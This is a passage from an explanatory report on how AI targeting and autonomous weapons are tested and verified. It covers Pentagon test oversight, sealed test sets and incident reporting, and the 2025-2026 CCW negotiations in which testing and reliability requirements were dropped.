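The United States has long used the first method for conventional weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, had access to classified results and published annual reports for the public. By August 2026 it had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Two members of Congress objected that transparency about whether weapons were safe and effective was one of the office's most important functions. An office that tests without publishing can still inform the Pentagon's decisions, but outsiders have to take its conclusions on trust.

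Other parts of the Pentagon's testing system are weak too. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks supplied by the companies whose products it buys. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for both. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its 10 posts as of February 2026.

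*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's core instructions for testing software are less specific about acceptance criteria for AI and about changed conditions, but that supplementary guidance covers both. It is less certain whether programmes follow this guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined selected military uses of AI, including automatic target recognition. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), officials in four of the 10 cases said that no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials in three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs.

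Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent tests at universities and federally funded research centres, some of which already do classified evaluations. The testers would compare the software with human analysts on classified data, try to fool the software, and repeat the tests for each new version. They would be more credible than a supplier, but they would still depend on the government for money and access.

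With a sealed test set, developers submit their software without seeing the test images. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, has tested face-recognition programs this way for years. This prevents developers from tuning a program to the test images, as they can with a public collection such as MSTAR. But developers who submit many versions gradually learn which changes raise their scores, and the images go out of date as the war changes. The tester therefore has to limit submissions and keep adding new images.

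A sealed test also applies only to the version submitted. An army could publish a cryptographic hash of that version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors with access to a weapon could then confirm that it was running the software that passed, while the software stayed secret.

Incident reporting can reveal errors that testers did not anticipate. Since 2021, American road-safety regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. For weapons, incident reporting is still mostly a proposal. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a list of suggested practices for testing and evaluation, suggests that governments consider common rules on which incidents to investigate, who may see classified information and how much to disclose. It also recommends new tests before a system is moved to a different environment. CNAS (2024)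 describes a white paper on the same subject from a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, so rival powers may be able to discuss test procedures without exchanging test results.

Investigators would have to separate errors by the software from errors in the information it received. An American strike on a school in Iran in 2026 killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry report that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases more than to a specific AI error. Even a classifier that identified the building correctly could have matched it to an old record.

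Investigators also can't calculate an error rate from incident reports alone. As with the mines in Kuwait, they would need to know how many times the system was used. An army could help by publishing how many objects its software examined and flagged in each period, without saying where or how. Investigators would also need to learn of the mistakes, which is difficult when an army records everyone it kills as a combatant. For that, they would need evidence from the places that were hit, including from survivors.

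## Testing and reliability in the autonomous weapons talks

In July 2026 a draft text before the CCW would have required autonomous weapons to select and attack targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. The United States and Russia removed those words in September. An earlier draft had also named self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation, the three remedies from the mine debate. In November the CCW's Seventh Review Conference decided to keep writing an instrument until 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

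### The draft of December 2025

CCW members took up autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a group of governmental experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* follows the group's work. A review conference in December 2021 ended without agreement on a ban. Kahn (2021) reported in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* that many countries wanted a ban, but that the opponents included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel.

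In 2023 members gave the experts a more modest task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts would write the contents first, and members would decide afterwards whether to turn them into a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries in September 2025 considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 did a year later.

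The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what the experts had provisionally agreed by then. (The initials stand for the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.) Several provisions bear on reliability:

- **Effects:** Nobody may use a weapon whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.
- **Limits on use:** States should restrict the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
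- **Place and targets:** States should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".
- **Testing:** States should test and evaluate the weapon, "including realistic simulations" of its use.
- **Changes:** States should review modifications that significantly affect how the weapon selects targets. The weapon itself should not be able to make significant changes to its mission limits, for instance by learning during an attack.

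The text sets no permitted error rate and no required number of trials. Each state would investigate incidents through its own "internal mechanisms" and could choose whether to share its legal review practices.

The limits on use would still make testing more manageable. It takes about 60,000 trials to rule out a false positive rate above 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 sets of conditions. If an army restricts a weapon to two of those sets, such as open desert by day in clear air and in dusty air, 6,000 trials are enough. The smaller number is sufficient only if commanders keep to the restriction in wartime, and the draft has no outside check on that either.

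### Self-destruct mechanisms return

The December text also asks states to ensure that they can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or incorporate self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms". American diplomats described the same three mechanisms in 2002 when they argued for limits on anti-vehicle mines. The United States put them first among the humanitarian benefits of new weapons technology in its 2018 working paper.

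The new clause is much looser than the 1996 standard because it sets no deadline, no maximum failure rate and no requirement for a backup. Because of the words "and/or", an off switch operated by radio would be enough. An enemy can block the order to switch off by jamming the radio link, whereas a mine's battery runs down whatever the enemy does.

A self-destruct mechanism, like a mine's timer, does not improve a weapon's choice of targets. A drone that circles for 40 minutes and then destroys itself will not kill a farmer next year, but it can still attack a bus while it is circling. The mechanism is at least easy to test. About 300 trials without a failure would show that it fails less than 1 percent of the time in the conditions tested.

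The wording has since changed. The adopted elements call for the ability to stop or disable the weapons where feasible, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The article's summary of the elements doesn't include a particular mechanism. Amended Protocol II similarly requires timers on scatterable anti-vehicle mines only "to the extent feasible".

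### How "predictable" and "reliable" disappeared

The experts' draft report of July 2026 was stricter about evidence than the December text. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would require states to test the weapons in realistic and variable operational environments and ensure that the functions that identify, select and engage targets were adequately predictable and reliable. It also included requirements for traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered these requirements essential and urged governments to keep them.

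Reliability and predictability are different properties. A classifier is reliable if it rarely makes mistakes, and predictable if its users can foresee when it will make them. One that mislabels buses only in snow may have a low average error rate, but a commander who doesn't know about the snow cannot predict when it will fail. Engineers would find such a fault by testing in "variable" environments.

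The word "adequately" let each government set its own standard, so no one could have calculated from the July wording whether a weapon passed. Other governments would still have had a reason to ask what a state considered adequate and what tests it had done.

The experts' last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (Prokerala, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a provision on ethics, and a provision for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks. Neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry answered its questions.

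The American position seems at first to conflict with the Pentagon's own directive, which requires realistic tests and "sufficient confidence" that autonomous weapons will work as expected. The government may accept this duty but not want to answer to other countries for it. It may also have feared that opponents would treat any battlefield mistake as proof that a weapon was unreliable.

Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but thought it was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

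### A definition based on capability

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by an operator. Before the report was adopted without a vote, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that, as he read it, the definition did not depend on a system's intended purpose or "primary function". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of his remarks, he also said that the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them.

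Mine negotiators had the same argument over the word "primarily" in the 1996 definition of an anti-personnel mine, and the drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty dropped the word. A definition based on capability likewise stops a government from exempting an autonomous weapon by claiming it has another main purpose.

It also raises a difficulty for testers. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, whereas the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a military network, one sensor may find a target today and a different one tomorrow, with other software passing the information to the weapon. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon system. If so, testers cannot try every combination beforehand, and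 a good result with one camera is weak evidence of how the same missile will perform with another.

### What each side would have to prove

The three main positions differ in what they ask a government to show about a weapon, and in who would judge the evidence.

| Position | What someone would have to show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law with national reviews | That the law does not prohibit the weapon | The government's own reviewers |
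| ICRC proposal | That the weapon does not target people, attacks only objects that are military by nature, and has effects its users can foresee and limit | Not specified |
| Treaty talks proposed by seven states | Left to the negotiations | Left to the negotiations |

#### Existing law and national reviews

The United States argued in a paper dated 4 November 2026 that a non-binding document would be best. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the argument, governments could easily revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

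The point about revision is somewhat persuasive, since the 1996 percentages have stayed the same for thirty years, while targeting software can change within a month. But the last point would require critics to show that existing law is failing. The armies that use the weapons hold most of the evidence critics would need, such as error rates and records of rejected targets. GAO had the same trouble when it asked the Pentagon for old mine tests.

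On the last day of the September session, Türkiye's delegate said that each state would review its weapons according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Under this approach, a government could test a weapon thoroughly and reject it if it performed badly, but other countries would have to trust the government's account of doing so.

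#### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC wanted governments to keep the July draft and add two rules. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording comes almost unchanged from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The other would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

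The ICRC gave legal reasons for both. It found it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. For objects, it gave the example of a civilian bus, which, unlike a tank, can be a military target while it carries troops and a civilian vehicle again by the time the weapon strikes.

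The two rules would also eliminate the need for the claims that are hardest to test. Nobody would have to establish how often software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, which is hard to measure because even the reference records may be wrong. Testers would still have to measure how often a weapon mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, but they can do that by putting bulldozers on a test range. The 1997 ban simplified the mine question in a similar way, by covering mines based on what set them off, regardless of how reliable their timers were.

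A ban on targeting people would, however, be harder to police than the ban on anti-personnel mines. A mine's fuze is a physical part that an inspector can identify, but a drone's list of permitted targets is a software setting that an army could change from vehicles to people overnight. If a drone kills someone, the wreckage may not show whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The ICRC's paper does not propose inspectors or a complaints procedure, so governments would have to add them. An army under attack by infantry would also object to giving up a weapon against lawful targets, as armies did with mines.

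#### A treaty with the details to follow

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Their proposal contained no specific prohibitions or restrictions (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Negotiations would have started from the elements agreed in September, which no longer included the words on predictability and reliability.

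Leaving out the details helped the seven gather support, but it also means that supporting a treaty does not imply supporting any particular test. A treaty could prohibit weapons that target people, set an error rate, require independent inspection, or do none of these. Even a binding treaty would add little evidence about reliability if, like the 1996 protocol, it left governments to check their own weapons.

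### The Seventh Review Conference

Supporters of a treaty had the backing of many countries when they arrived in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Guardian put the number of countries pushing for a new law at more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

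Most of the discussion at the conference concerned a compromise by Elmer Schialer of Peru, which called for 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority backed it early in the week. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one.

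The proposal then lost its content in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs:

1. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon the text spoke of a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. It later became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
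3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates saw a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Delegates said the Russian ambassador had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed a mandate for a treaty, though Russia's objections were the main issue in the final hours.

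According to 日本時事新聞's report on the version the UN posted, the final document gives the experts ten days of meetings a year, beginning on 1 March 2027. They must consider how existing law applies, what would help governments carry it out, and whether the law needs developing. Their report, due in 2028, must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They must agree on the report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

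The experts may now write an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate allowed them to write only its elements. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and both descriptions are fair. In practice, testing requirements can return to the text only if the two governments that removed them agree.

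### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Bot Mutiny also cites the Guardian's observation that the CCW has made no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The last such law was Amended Protocol II, the mine standard of May 1996. A later protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing up explosives after a war. Governments wrote the Mine Ban Treaty and the cluster munitions treaty outside the CCW after its members failed to agree on a ban.

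Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons are in a weaker position now than their counterparts on mines were in May 1996. By then, the need for consensus had greatly diluted the mine limits, but the talks had produced a binding text with percentages in it, and the 2026 talks produced neither. Support for going further is still broad. If all 98 states in the campaign's count were among the CCW's 128 members, they would exceed the two-thirds threshold, 86 states, that the Oslo conference used for mines in 1997.

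The first public calls to leave seem to have come from observers rather than governments. Løvold, who had reported on the talks throughout, wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Paul Hannon replied in a comment that the CCW had "achieved nothing of substance since 1995", a period that includes the 1996 mine standard. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, said the result called the negotiating framework into question. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also mentioned that states could make a formal proposal within the convention if consensus failed. No government appears to have issued an invitation like Canada's in October 1996.

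Several governments object to moving the talks out of the CCW. Türkiye wants to keep them there and to keep the consensus rule. Japan said in 2024 that the states with advanced technology had to take part, and that it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones. The United States has resisted moving the talks to the General Assembly. When it voted against a separate resolution on military AI, it warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

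Their best argument is that a treaty without the main military powers would bind only countries that were already willing to hold back. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for mines. Mines were cheap and many small armies used them, so a treaty could prevent many injuries even without the United States or Russia. Only a few countries have the most advanced targeting software, and some of them voted against the October resolution. The argument may weaken as cheap attack drones spread.

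Supporters of an outside treaty reply that it can restrain countries that never join. An ICRC disarmament adviser cited the mine and cluster munition treaties as examples, according to *美俄在联合国闭门删掉了AI武器的“人类刹车”，11月将迎关键一役* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The evidence is mixed. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but laid almost no mines for three decades after 1991. Russia, which also never joined, has scattered large numbers of them in Ukraine, and five European members have left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

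A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could also give members a way to question one another's evidence, which the CCW drafts do not. The Mine Ban Treaty lets a majority send a fact-finding mission to a member suspected of breaking the rules. A similar mission for autonomous weapons would need access to software, test results and strike records, which even governments that want a treaty might hesitate to show foreign inspectors.
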